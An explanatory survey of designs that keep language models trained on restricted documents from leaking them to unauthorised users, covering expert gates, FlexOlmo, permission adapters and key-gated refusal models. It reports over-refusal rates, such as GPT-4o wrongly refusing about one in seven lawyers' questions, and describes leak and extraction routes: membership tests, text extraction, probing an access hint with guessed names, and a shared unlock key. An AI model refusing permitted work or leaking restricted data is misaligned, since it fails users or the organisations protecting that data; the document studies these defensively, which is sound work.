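The design has to satisfy non-interference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for ordinary computers in 1982. For a language model, it means that a user's output must not depend on the contents of training documents she isn't allowed to read. Suppose a company trains a model on its price lists and a merger plan, and a sales clerk may read only the price lists. If the company replaced the merger plan with a different document and trained the model again, the clerk should get exactly the same output.

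In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Tiwari and colleagues use, the training set D consists of m domains, d₁ to d_m. A user's access policy a is the set of domains she may read, and M_D(a, x) is the output that a model trained on D gives to her question x. Take any other training set D′ that matches D on every domain in a, however much it differs elsewhere. Non-interference requires that:

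if d_j = d′_j for every domain j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every question x

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so "output" here means the probabilities of all possible answers. Those probabilities must be exactly the same whatever the closed documents contain, whereas differential privacy allows them to shift a little. The closed documents also must not affect when the model stops writing.

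A system built this way can meet the strict rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed if the rule applies to the parts a user receives rather than to everything the company has trained. Those parts were trained only on public text and documents that user may read.

### Why not train separate models?

A company could get the same guarantee by training a separate model for each access policy, but it could need up to 2^m models for m domains, because each domain can be either open or closed to a user. With 20 domains, that is up to 1,048,576 models.

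Few organisations would need a model for every combination of compartments, because they can skip combinations that no employee holds. The hypothetical agency with 20 compartments, where each analyst belongs to three, would need at most 1,140 models. Even so, its engineers would have to train on each compartment's files up to 171 times, once for every model that includes them. With one part per compartment, they would train on each set of files once.

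Training one complete model per domain would also take only 20 training runs, but none of an analyst's three models could use what the other two had learned. Tiwari and colleagues found that combining two to four domains gave the best results when the subject of a text was unknown or the user could not access the text's own domain.

### Experts and the gate

Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and keep its weights fixed. For each domain, they add an expert, a separate set of weights trained only on that domain's documents. They tried five kinds of expert, from a full copy of the model to a small adapter. The adapters were almost as accurate as the full copies and had far fewer weights to train, so the researchers used adapters in the remaining tests.

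For each question, a program called the gate chooses the most relevant experts, usually three. Using every permitted expert would take more computation and give worse results, because irrelevant experts add noise.

Many models contain experts and a gate, a design called a mixture of experts. The gate normally learns from the whole training set which expert suits which text, and this would break non-interference even if the gate chose only permitted experts. Suppose a closed merger plan repeatedly mentions a supplier called Northfield alongside legal terms. A gate trained on the plan might learn to send questions about Northfield to the contracts expert. A sales clerk who asks about Northfield would then get an answer from that expert instead of the pricing expert. She is allowed to use both, but the gate chose between them based on a document she is not allowed to read, and the answer could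 suggest that Northfield is involved in a legal matter.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed three gates that don't learn from all the domains together:

- **Known domain.** The user names the domain her text belongs to, such as the project she is working on. Before the system opens, engineers test every expert on sample text from every domain and record the scores in a table. The gate looks up the named domain, ignores the experts closed to the user and picks those with the best scores. If she names a closed domain, she gets only an error message.
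- **Pairwise comparison.** A small language model called BERT turns the start of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers, much as the search program in retrieval does with a question. Engineers have already done the same for each domain. The gate compares the user's list with those of her permitted domains and picks the closest.
- **Clusters.** Engineers sort similar domains into groups in advance. The gate finds the closest group that contains a permitted domain, and then compares the text only with the permitted domains in that group. This is faster when there are very many domains.

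The second and third gates also favour domains with more training data, because their experts tend to be better trained. They add λS to each domain's similarity score, where S is the domain's share of all the training samples open to the user and λ is 0.4 in most of the tests. A domain with a similarity of 0.70 and 10% of the samples scores 0.74, while one with a similarity of 0.65 and 60% of the samples scores 0.89. The total used to calculate S should leave out closed domains, because otherwise it would change whenever one of them grew.

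The cluster gate appears to allow a leak from closed domains. It calculates each group's centre from permitted domains only, but engineers form the groups from all domains, including closed ones. A change in a closed domain could therefore move two open domains into different groups and alter which experts the gate picks. The leak would be tiny, but any leak violates the definition. Engineers could avoid it by forming the groups from public text or by using pairwise comparison, which caused no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

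### Combining the experts' answers

The system can combine the chosen experts in two ways. In output ensembling, each expert runs separately and gives its own probabilities for the next word. The system averages them, giving more weight to experts that predicted the text so far more accurately. Suppose three experts gave that text probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they give the word "invoice" chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the combined chance is:

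0.6 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

The other method, parameter merging, averages the experts' weights according to their gate scores and runs the resulting single expert. This needs less computation but was less accurate in the tests. Both methods use only permitted experts, so neither lets in information from a closed domain.

### Tests on Reddit posts and computer code

Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a year of comments from 50 Reddit forums and Meta's OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a domain. They drew hundreds of access policies at random and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

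| Test | Experts, all domains open | One model fine-tuned on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit (GPT-2) | 38% lower | 48% lower |
| Code (OPT) | 44–62% lower, depending on the programming language | About 75% lower |

Both columns show the change from a model trained only on public data, so the 38% doesn't mean 38% more answers were correct. The single fine-tuned model in the last column is insecure because it gives every user the benefit of every domain. The difference between the columns is roughly how much performance is lost by keeping the domains apart. For users with access to only one Reddit forum, the reduction averaged 11.5%.

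The gains were only slightly smaller when a text's own forum or repository was closed, as long as many others were open. This is encouraging for users with limited access, but it also suggests that the experts had mostly learned general features, such as how people write on Reddit or lay out Python code. A company could teach a model some of that from documents open to all its staff. Perplexity on ordinary text doesn't show whether an expert has learned the specific facts that make a restricted file valuable.

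The reported overhead of 1.9% measures only the extra time needed to generate text. GPT-2 Large took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4 to write 500 tokens, with three experts running in parallel on three graphics processors. The user waits hardly any longer, but the operator needs about three times the hardware. GPT-2 Large also has only 774 million weights, far fewer than current commercial models.

The speed and accuracy tests also differed in how much text the gates read. When a gate had to identify the domain from the user's text, it normally read 10,000 tokens in the accuracy tests and 100 in the speed test. Some forums could be recognised from 128 tokens, but a few needed about 8,000, so a one-line question could go to the wrong experts unless the user names the domain.

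### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied a similar idea to a much larger model in *FlexOlmo* (2025). They mainly wanted to let data owners, such as hospitals, contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner can decide who may use its contribution and when, and can withdraw it at any time.

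Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains attention, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An owner adds a contribution as follows:

1. The owner downloads the public model and copies its feed-forward networks. The copies become the owner's expert.
2. The owner trains the expert on its private data next to the original networks. The public model, including its attention layers, stays fixed.
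3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents the subject of its data. The router, FlexOlmo's version of the gate, uses this list to decide which tokens to send to the expert.
4. The owner sends Ai2 the expert and the list, but not the data.

Experts trained without the fixed public model became too different to work together. Training each expert to work with the same public model also lets it work with experts it was never trained with. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes its expert and its list.

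The full version combines the public model with seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. The experiment simulated "closed" data, much of which came from the public web. The average score on 31 tasks was 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the combined model, an increase of 24%, although the paper's abstract reports 41%.

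Shi and colleagues also compared a smaller version, with three experts, with models trained on all the data together:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Trained on everything, with the same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained on everything, with twice the computing and all the data | 51.5 |

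FlexOlmo scored higher than a model with full access to the data when both used the same amount of computing, but 3.7 points lower when both used the same amount of data.

### Whether removal is complete

Shi and colleagues promise that removing an expert completely removes its data. Without router tuning, this promise is as strong as non-interference, because each expert and its list depend only on the public model and one owner's data. Deleting both removes everything that came from that owner. An operator could do the same for each question by removing the experts closed to the user before the router chooses. Shi and colleagues mention users with different access rights as a reason for the design, but they tested removing the news expert for everyone, which made news writing worse and hardly changed other tasks.

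Router tuning weakens non-interference. In this optional step, a program picks public documents that resemble each owner's private data, and engineers train the whole router on them. The selection therefore depends on private data. If an intelligence office's closed reports concern a foreign port, the program will pick articles about ports, and training on them can change how the router treats every other expert. Those changes remain after the office's expert is removed. They probably reveal very little, but an operator who wants strict non-interference would need to skip the tuning, which lowers the average score by about one point.

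The option to remove an expert also doesn't protect its training data while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted a document as extracted if one of ten attempts closely matched the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert switched on, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data and 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen them. Users cleared for a domain are allowed to see its documents anyway, so this doesn't break the strict rule. Extraction matters more for the staff who run the system, because they hold every expert and could try to extract text from all of them.

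### Successors that mix the domains

In 2026 researchers improved on FlexOlmo's performance, mostly by letting the parts learn from one another's data, which weakens access control.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAR, Ai2's successor to FlexOlmo. BAR is meant to add skills to a finished chat model without retraining all of it, which FlexOlmo's fixed shared layers made harder. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with those layers fixed and 46.4 when training could change the ones that read and produce tokens. BAR therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers. Engineers then average the resulting versions of those layers and train the router on examples from every domain.

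BAR scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained from an earlier stage on all the data. But if one domain were secret, the averaged layers and the router would still be influenced by its data after the operator switched off that domain's expert. For each user, the operator could average only the layers of the experts that user may use, much as Tiwari and colleagues merge adapters, but would also need a router trained without data from the domains closed to that user.

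*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) criticises FlexOlmo for choosing public documents that are too similar and for leaving them out of the experts' training. Its method picks more varied documents, includes them in each expert's training, and finally trains the experts and router together on the documents selected for all the owners. It performed better than earlier methods on images and text. The paper promises that raw private data never leaves its owner, but this does not determine who may use the finished model. After the joint training, each expert has learned from public documents chosen to resemble the other owners' private data.

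In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) drop fixed domains, arguing that they limit what a model can learn. During training, all the tokens in a document must use the same small pool of experts, and groups for subjects such as mathematics form without anyone labelling the data. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. However, the whole model trains on all the data. Switching off the experts that handle medicine would make the model worse at medicine, but it would not guarantee that the remaining weights held nothing from a medical file.

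### A lock on a current model

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) kept the separation strict and tested whether software could reliably enforce it. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights, and trained only these additions. Before the router chooses, the software sets the score of every expert the user isn't allowed to use to minus infinity, so the router can't select it. The software takes permissions from the login system, not from the user's text, and treats a missing or garbled permission as a refusal.

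The tests covered 64 scenarios, including users who posed as administrators and batches that mixed permitted and refused requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the software should have refused access. Models also store intermediate results to avoid reprocessing a conversation, and results from a private expert could remain after a user loses access. To prevent this leak, the software labels each stored result with the permission used to produce it and does not reuse it under a different one.

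The private experts raised the score on one test of tool use from 50.7% to 72.0% and on another from 56% to 61%, but made no real difference on a third. Huang and Singh warn that refusing access doesn't prove that the public model lacks the same skill. This is a serious limit for a company that sells skills, but less so for one that protects documents, because a public model can't learn an unpublished merger plan. The larger limitation is that they tested only one private group, which each request either used or did not, and did not test users with different combinations of domains.

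### Documents with several groups of readers

Real documents don't fall neatly into one department each. The merger plan in the earlier example belongs to both Legal and Finance, so neither department can simply put it in its own expert and share that expert with all its usual readers. The company can solve this by making one domain for each distinct ACL:

| Expert's training documents | Legal | Finance | HR | Sales |
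|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract templates and price list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merger plan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay policy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

With these four experts, every group can use a model that has learned from all the documents the group may read. The best single model for the same company left out HR, the merger plan and the pay policy.

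The software can also switch on fewer experts than a user is cleared for. If a lawyer writes to colleagues in HR and Sales, the software can limit the assistant to the handbook expert, which is open to all three. An officer with a Top Secret clearance could switch off every classified expert before asking for a summary of a public parking memo, so the summary would need no classification.

Permission changes also become easier to handle. If the company removes Sales' access to the contract templates, it must retrain the second expert without them and can retrain the third to include them. The other two experts don't need retraining.

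But the number of possible ACLs also grows exponentially, since n groups allow 2ⁿ − 1 different lists. Most never occur, but a company with a million documents under 500 ACLs would still need 500 experts. Each would train on 2,000 documents on average, though some would have only one or two. Engineers could give such an expert more text by adding any document that all its users may read. For example, the merger plan's expert could also train on the handbook. If the company later restricted access to the handbook, however, it would have to retrain both that expert and the handbook's own.

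### The cost of many domains

FlexOlmo's seven experts add about 30 billion weights to the public model, or roughly 4.3 billion each. At that size, 500 experts would have more than 2 trillion weights. Only a few run at once, but the operator has to store them all and load the right ones quickly. *FlexMoRE*, a variant of FlexOlmo, saves weights by replacing some full experts with adapters attached to the public expert (*FlexMoRE*, 2026). The adapters can differ in size, so a small domain can use fewer weights than a large one.

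Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, and the smallest of the closed collections contained about 10 billion. Few departments have written close to that much, so FlexOlmo's scores don't show what an expert could learn from a typical department's files. The Reddit tests are more relevant because their smallest domain had only about 19,000 tokens.

Upgrading the model at the centre of BAR also means retraining every expert, as Morrison and colleagues note. The same applies to any expert built to fit one particular base model, so an agency would have to retrain as often as it would with a separate model for each compartment.

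### What separate experts cannot learn together

Experts can combine skills they learned separately. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions from many subjects, the public model in Shi and colleagues' full experiment scored 26.2, the best individual expert scored 27.0, and the experts together scored 30.9. Separate training worked less well for other skills. In the smaller experiment, FlexOlmo scored 17.3 on coding, while the model trained on all the data scored 27.0.

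Linking facts is probably harder than combining skills. Suppose the statements that let Treutlein and colleagues' models identify a hidden city were split evenly between two compartments. Each expert might have too few statements to identify the city, and averaging their predictions would not identify it either. An analyst cleared for both compartments would miss a connection that a single model trained on both might have found. Neither Tiwari and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this kind of task.

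An agency could train an extra expert on data from both compartments for people admitted to both. Doing this for every combination of compartments would require the large number of models that the design was meant to avoid. It makes more sense for the few pairs where analysts already suspect a connection, but that would miss unsuspected connections, which may be the most valuable.

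## Separate adapters for separate permissions: PermLLM, AC-LoRA and AdapterSwap

An adapter has far fewer weights than one of FlexOlmo's experts, so it is practical for an organisation to train one for each security domain. In AdapterSwap, PermLLM and AC-LoRA, everyone shares a public model, and when a user asks a question, software attaches only the adapters she is cleared to use. Combining adapters for a user with several permissions is the hard part, and each system does it differently.

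### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones, apart from a fixed scaling factor:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. Their product has the same shape as W, so the software can add it to W. At r = 16, B and A together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. A higher rank lets the adapter make more complicated changes but requires more weights.

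Training on a domain's documents changes only A and B. If the software leaves out BA, the model is exactly the public one again and contains nothing from those documents.

A rank-64 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama-2-7B adds about 160 million weights to the model's roughly 7 billion. Five hundred of these adapters would have about 80 billion weights in total, compared with more than 2 trillion for 500 of FlexOlmo's experts.

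### AdapterSwap

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) treats each of 21 websites, including Wired and Booking.com, as a security domain and trains a separate adapter on each. A search program compares the user's text with samples from every site, ranks the adapters and skips any the user isn't allowed to use.

The researchers gave the system the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. This tested memory, because each adapter had already trained on its site's documents ten times.

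| Model | Perplexity with the site's adapter open | Perplexity with it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Closing the adapter clearly removed most of what the system had memorized. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the system then used another website's adapter, which may predict the text worse than the public model alone would.

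Combining adapters worked badly. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 2.4 with the best-ranked adapter to 19.5 with the best two and 25.8 with the best three. For Gemma-7B, three adapters gave a perplexity of 1,456. Only one adapter was trained on each document, so the others were little help, but in practice, too, a user's permitted adapters will often include some that don't help with her question.

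Replacing a single adapter worked much better. The researchers deleted documents from a site's collection and retrained only that site's adapter. Perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8, depending on the model. Retraining took as little as one eightieth of the computing needed to fine-tune on the whole collection, and it left the other adapters unchanged.

The search program breaks strict non-interference, as does a gate trained on every domain. Engineers fit it to samples from all the sites at once, so a change in a closed domain can alter which open adapter it selects, even though no closed adapter runs.

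### PermLLM's definition of a correct answer

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines when such a system enforces permissions correctly, and calls a model that does so a PermLLM. A response is "relevant" to a user's domains if the model produces it with the weights that those domains' documents changed during training, plus any weights that belong to no domain, such as the public model's. Access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant to that user's domains.

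Read literally, this definition is too weak. In an ordinary model fine-tuned on everything, every domain changes all the weights, so every answer would count as relevant to every user. The definition also has to require that no domain closed to the user changed the weights in use. Jayaraman and colleagues' proof does establish this for their own designs, because each adapter learns only from its assigned domains.

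They propose three designs for users with several permissions:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain, runs all the adapters the user is cleared for and averages their results inside the model.
- **Merge** starts with the same adapters but combines their weights in advance, making one new adapter for each combination of domains that users hold.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on all the documents in each combination.

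None of these needs a search program to choose adapters, because the user's permissions determine them. This avoids AdapterSwap's flaw.

Union follows the strict rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, but trains a small adapter instead of a whole model. In the example company with five documents, Legal may read all five, Finance four, Sales three and HR two. The company would need four Union adapters, one for each group, and would train on 14 documents in total (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) instead of five, because some documents go into several adapters. That is manageable, but for the hypothetical agency with 20 compartments, Union would require training on the same files repeatedly, as separate models would.

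### Measuring the separation

To check that a system works as designed, an auditor can log in as two users with no domains in common and ask both accounts the same questions about the first user's documents. Jayaraman and colleagues score each set of answers from 0 to 1 for how much it reflects those documents. The difference is the access advantage:

score with access − score without access ≥ α

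The auditor chooses the threshold α and averages the difference over many questions and pairs of users. There are two versions of the measure.

The Utility Gap Index (UGI) compares the quality of the adapters' answers. Suppose the HR adapter answers 70% of HR questions correctly and the Legal adapter 20%, a gap of 0.50. On legal questions, the Legal adapter scores 60% and the HR adapter 30%, a gap of 0.30. The UGI is the average of the two gaps, 0.40.

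The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference. The auditor switches on the HR adapter and runs a membership test on documents from HR's training data and from another domain. Suppose three HR documents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three legal documents score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The HR document scores higher in eight of the nine possible HR-legal pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the DDI is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. A high score is good here because it shows that a user cleared for HR is getting the HR adapter, although in a privacy test it would indicate a leak.

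### Results on five datasets

Jayaraman and colleagues tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their first preprint used four datasets, and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference added a fifth, PubMedQA. These are the results for Llama:

| Dataset | Domains | DDI, one domain open | UGI with Activate, two domains open | UGI with Merge | UGI with Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
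| WMDP (questions about weapons) | 3 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 4 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| PubMedQA (medical articles) | 10 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The DDI ranges cover five different membership tests. The UGI figures measure exact accuracy, except for PubMedQA, where they measure overlap in wording.

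Union was the best design for people with several permissions. Activate got drastically worse when more than two domains were open. Merge did better than Activate there but still got worse with each added domain, while Union kept its advantage beyond four. If the example company trained one adapter for each distinct access control list, a lawyer would be cleared for all four, so under Activate or Merge the employee with the most access would probably get the worst answers.

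The UGI can give false alarms. Jayaraman and colleagues write that an accuracy gap above 0.2 is enough to infer that access control is working. With two domains open, Merge passes that test only on WMDP, although it never used a closed adapter on any dataset. Its scores are low because merged adapters are of poor quality. On PubMedQA, the UGI is close to zero for a different reason. The researchers used software to sort similar articles into its ten domains, so an adapter trained on one domain does almost as well on another, even though the adapters are separate.

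Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer the DDI, but it can miss leaks. If someone accidentally put ten pages of the merger plan into the Sales adapter's training data, the adapter would still recognise thousands of sales documents, and the DDI would barely change. A high DDI may also partly reflect subject matter, because one domain's text can be easier for a model to predict than another's even before it trains on either. The DDI is better at detecting when a system attaches the wrong adapter.

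An auditor could check for leaks by logging in as a user who can't access the merger plan, then running a membership test on the plan and on similar documents that no adapter was trained on. If the plan looked more like training data than the other documents did, its text had probably been used to train an adapter it should have been kept out of. A clean result, like a failed attempt to extract the text, would be weaker evidence that the plan had not leaked.

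### AC-LoRA

Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, tried to get good answers from several adapters without training a new one for each combination. The system works as follows:

1. Engineers train a separate adapter on each set of restricted documents, with no document in more than one set. They store it with embeddings of those documents, the lists of numbers that a vector database also uses.
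2. When a user asks a question, the system compares it with the embeddings and retrieves the closest adapters that her permissions allow.
3. It combines the adapters' outputs, giving more weight to those whose documents are closer to the question.

The last two steps need no training, so an administrator can add an adapter without retraining a gate. They also deal with part of Activate's problem, because they give an adapter for an unrelated subject little weight or leave it off.

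Lazier and colleagues report that AC-LoRA matched or beat the best existing methods of mixing adapters on two text datasets, and that the design also works for images. Comparing it with other mixing methods is a fairly weak test, given how much worse Merge was than Union. The comparison also does not show how close AC-LoRA comes to a single adapter trained on everything the user may read.

According to the notes published with its code, Huawei's *AC-LoRA* gives users a hint when the most relevant adapter may be closed to them. The hint helps employees who need to request access, but it also weakens secrecy. If a sales clerk asks whether the company is about to buy a supplier called Northfield, a hint would suggest that the company has relevant information she can't see. She could then try other suppliers' names to see which also produce the hint. A company that wanted strict non-interference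 would have to turn the hint off.

### Can merged adapters be improved?

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether merged adapters work better together when the direction and size of their weight changes are averaged separately. This method had no consistent advantage over plain averaging, and the amount of overlap between the adapters' weight changes was a poor guide to how well they worked together. The researchers suggest that interference arises later, when the model processes the combined changes.

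Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also warn that combining adapters does not provide strict isolation, because a membership test could still tell the domains apart. Jayaraman and colleagues treat the same kind of result as a sign of success. The test doesn't support the warning, because it examined adapters that were switched on, and showing a leak would require evidence from a domain that was switched off.

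Like FlexOlmo's experts, merged adapters may fail to connect facts learned separately. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* studies two-step questions that require such a connection, and cites earlier findings that LoRA adapters have trouble integrating new knowledge. Union at least trains one adapter on both facts, although this doesn't guarantee that it will connect them.

### What the design guarantees and what it assumes

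| | AdapterSwap | PermLLM | AC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed adapters take part in answers | No | No | No |
| Other effects of closed documents | They can change which open adapter the search program picks | None if the assumptions below hold | They can trigger the hint |
| Answers for people with several permissions | Much worse with two or three adapters than with one | Good with Union, worse with Merge and Activate | As good as or better than other mixing methods |
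| Number of domains | 21 in the tests | 3 to 10 in the tests, and the researchers report trouble beyond a handful | One adapter per set of documents, with no extra training for combinations |

The first row is the strongest argument for adapters. An adapter may be in memory because another user needs it, but the system never runs it for users without permission, so their questions can't extract text from it.

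This guarantee depends first on identifying the user correctly. The proof for PermLLM assumes that the login system has the correct list of domains for each user and that the user cannot alter it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes a different check. Each adapter has a token derived from the organisation's secret key, and a small router is trained to recognise that token. A table of permissions gives the same result every time, whereas a trained router might misinterpret an unusual request, so engineers would have to test how often that happens.

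The documents must also be in the right domains, because a misfiled document does the same harm as a wrong access control list in Copilot Tuning. Overlapping permissions make misfiling more likely, and Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps.

Finally, as under the strict rule, the starting model must contain nothing restricted. This is hard to check in a model that someone else trained. Jayaraman and colleagues did not know whether their models had been trained on the Reuters articles in RCV1. They could only infer from the models' poor initial predictions that the articles were either absent from the training data or forgotten.

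Adapters also can't enforce permissions more finely than the training data is divided. IBM recommends them for cases where permissions on whole documents are too coarse. For example, executives may be allowed to read an entire product plan, while a contractor may see only the part about one feature. An adapter trained on the whole plan would learn about every feature, so the company would first have to prepare a separate version for the contractor. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* takes this approach, training one adapter on the full data and another on data with the sensitive details masked.

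### Running hundreds of adapters

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that adapters become expensive to run and maintain as the number of roles grows. Memory is a bigger problem than storage, because disks are cheap, while the graphics processor that runs the model has much less space and needs most of it for users' conversations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found in *CLIMB* that only a few adapters may fit in the rest. When users need more adapters than fit, the processor has to stop and fetch them, and the longest waits for an answer can rise suddenly.

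AC-LoRA's code can load all the adapters at the start, which takes more memory, or load them on demand, which takes more time. An operator could also send users with similar permissions to the same machine, so each machine needs fewer adapters.

The choice between Union and separate adapters depends mostly on how many different sets of permissions the users have. A law firm with six stable departments could train six Union adapters and retrain them when its files change. An agency with hundreds of short-lived project teams would probably do better with one adapter per project and a system like AC-LoRA to combine them, even if analysts on many projects get weaker answers. When a project ends, the agency can delete that project's adapter without retraining the others, whereas under Union or Merge it would have to replace every combined adapter that includes the project.

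## One shared model trained to withhold answers from unauthorised users

With separate adapters, an organisation may need hundreds of small models, and people who hold several permissions can get weaker answers. The organisation can avoid both problems by training one model on all its documents, giving everyone access to it and teaching it to refuse questions a user isn't authorised to have answered. However, the restricted information is then in the weights that every user queries, and only the model's refusals protect it.

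With this approach, the hypothetical agency with 20 compartments would maintain one model instead of 20 or 1,140, and would train only once for each new base model. An analyst admitted to two compartments could ask a question that depends on both, because the model learned from both together. Access rules could also apply to parts of a document, so a hospital's accountant could learn a treatment's cost from a record but not the diagnosis.

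*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument against checking answers with an outside filter. A model given no information about who is asking may mix restricted and public facts in the same answer. The filter then has to block the whole answer, even if the public facts alone would have answered the question.

### Answering only on a signal

SudoLM protects restricted knowledge with a secret key, a string of ten random tokens that the system places before an authorised user's question. Engineers train the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. For a restricted question, a full answer is better than a refusal if the key is present, and a refusal is better if it is absent. For a public question, a full answer is better with or without the key.

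The most relevant test used 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because the authors don't exist, the models could have learned about them only in fine-tuning, as they would learn about a company's private files. Liu and colleagues protected 20 of the authors and left the other 180 public. Their published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Model | Restricted questions answered without the key | Questions wrongly refused |
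|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 4.7% |

The paper's headline scores look much better than this. Llama 3 made the right decision 94.75% of the time, but a model that answered every question would have scored 90.9%, because only 400 of the 4,400 test cases required a refusal. The test also appears to have reused the protected questions from training, which would make it easier. In a second test, on medical questions, all three models answered fewer than 1% of the restricted questions without the key and never refused a question they should have answered. Medicine as a whole is probably easier to recognise than 20 particular authors among 200.

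The models refused every restricted question when the researchers tried random wrong keys. But everyone with access shares one fixed key, so one careless employee could expose all the protected knowledge, and replacing the key requires retraining the model. The design also has only two levels of access, with the key and without it. Liu and colleagues suggest using several keys in future work.

In the similarly named *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), a small model adds the signal by rewriting every question before the main model sees it, so users never handle the signal themselves. The researchers randomly split the less common words in this model's vocabulary into two halves, and the model strongly favours one half for authorised users and the other for everyone else. The rewriting hardly changes a question's meaning. A strong model correctly answered 89.2% of a set of original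 questions and between 88% and 89% of the rewritten ones. The main model learns to answer questions in the authorised style and to refuse sensitive questions in the other. The system chooses the style from the user's login, so if an unauthorised user imitates the authorised style, the system still rewrites the question in the unauthorised one.

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini to reserve medical and legal answers for experts. On fresh questions from the collections used in training, both models refused unauthorised users every time. On four other collections the results varied widely:

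| Test questions | GPT-4.1-mini: wrongly answered | GPT-4.1-mini: wrongly refused | GPT-4o: wrongly answered | GPT-4o: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 36.2% | 0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| MMLU (medicine) | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| LegalBench (law) | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 15.2% |
| MMLU (law) | 12.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The "wrongly answered" columns count questions from unauthorised users, and the "wrongly refused" columns count questions from experts. The rewriting helped, since the same fine-tuning without it left GPT-4o refusing only 1% of the MedQA questions from unauthorised users. Saha and colleagues say their method "fails closed", meaning that it refuses when in doubt. That description fits GPT-4o, which refused about one in seven of the lawyers' LegalBench questions, but not GPT-4.1-mini on medicine.

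A simpler alternative is to run two models, one for each group of users. Saha and colleagues call this cumbersome because it needs separate training and storage. But with only two groups, the extra training and storage are modest, and a second model that never trained on the restricted material does not need to be taught to withhold it. Saha and colleagues present sudoLLM as an addition to existing layers of security.

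### Reasoning about permissions before answering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, have the model work out whether it may answer. The system attaches permission labels to the user and to any retrieved documents or software tools. The model then writes three short steps before its response:

1. It states which permission the question requires, along with the permissions for any documents or tools involved.
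2. It states which permissions the user holds.
3. It compares the two and records a decision.

The model answers only if the decision is to grant access. The training examples cover users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and members of the public with none. Because the user's labels are part of the input, an administrator can change what someone is allowed to ask without retraining the model.

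The researchers tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. When users had the wrong permission, the three models answered between 0% and 0.14% of ordinary questions, where 0.14% is one of the test's 732 questions. When users had no permission at all, Qwen answered 6.5% and the other two answered none.

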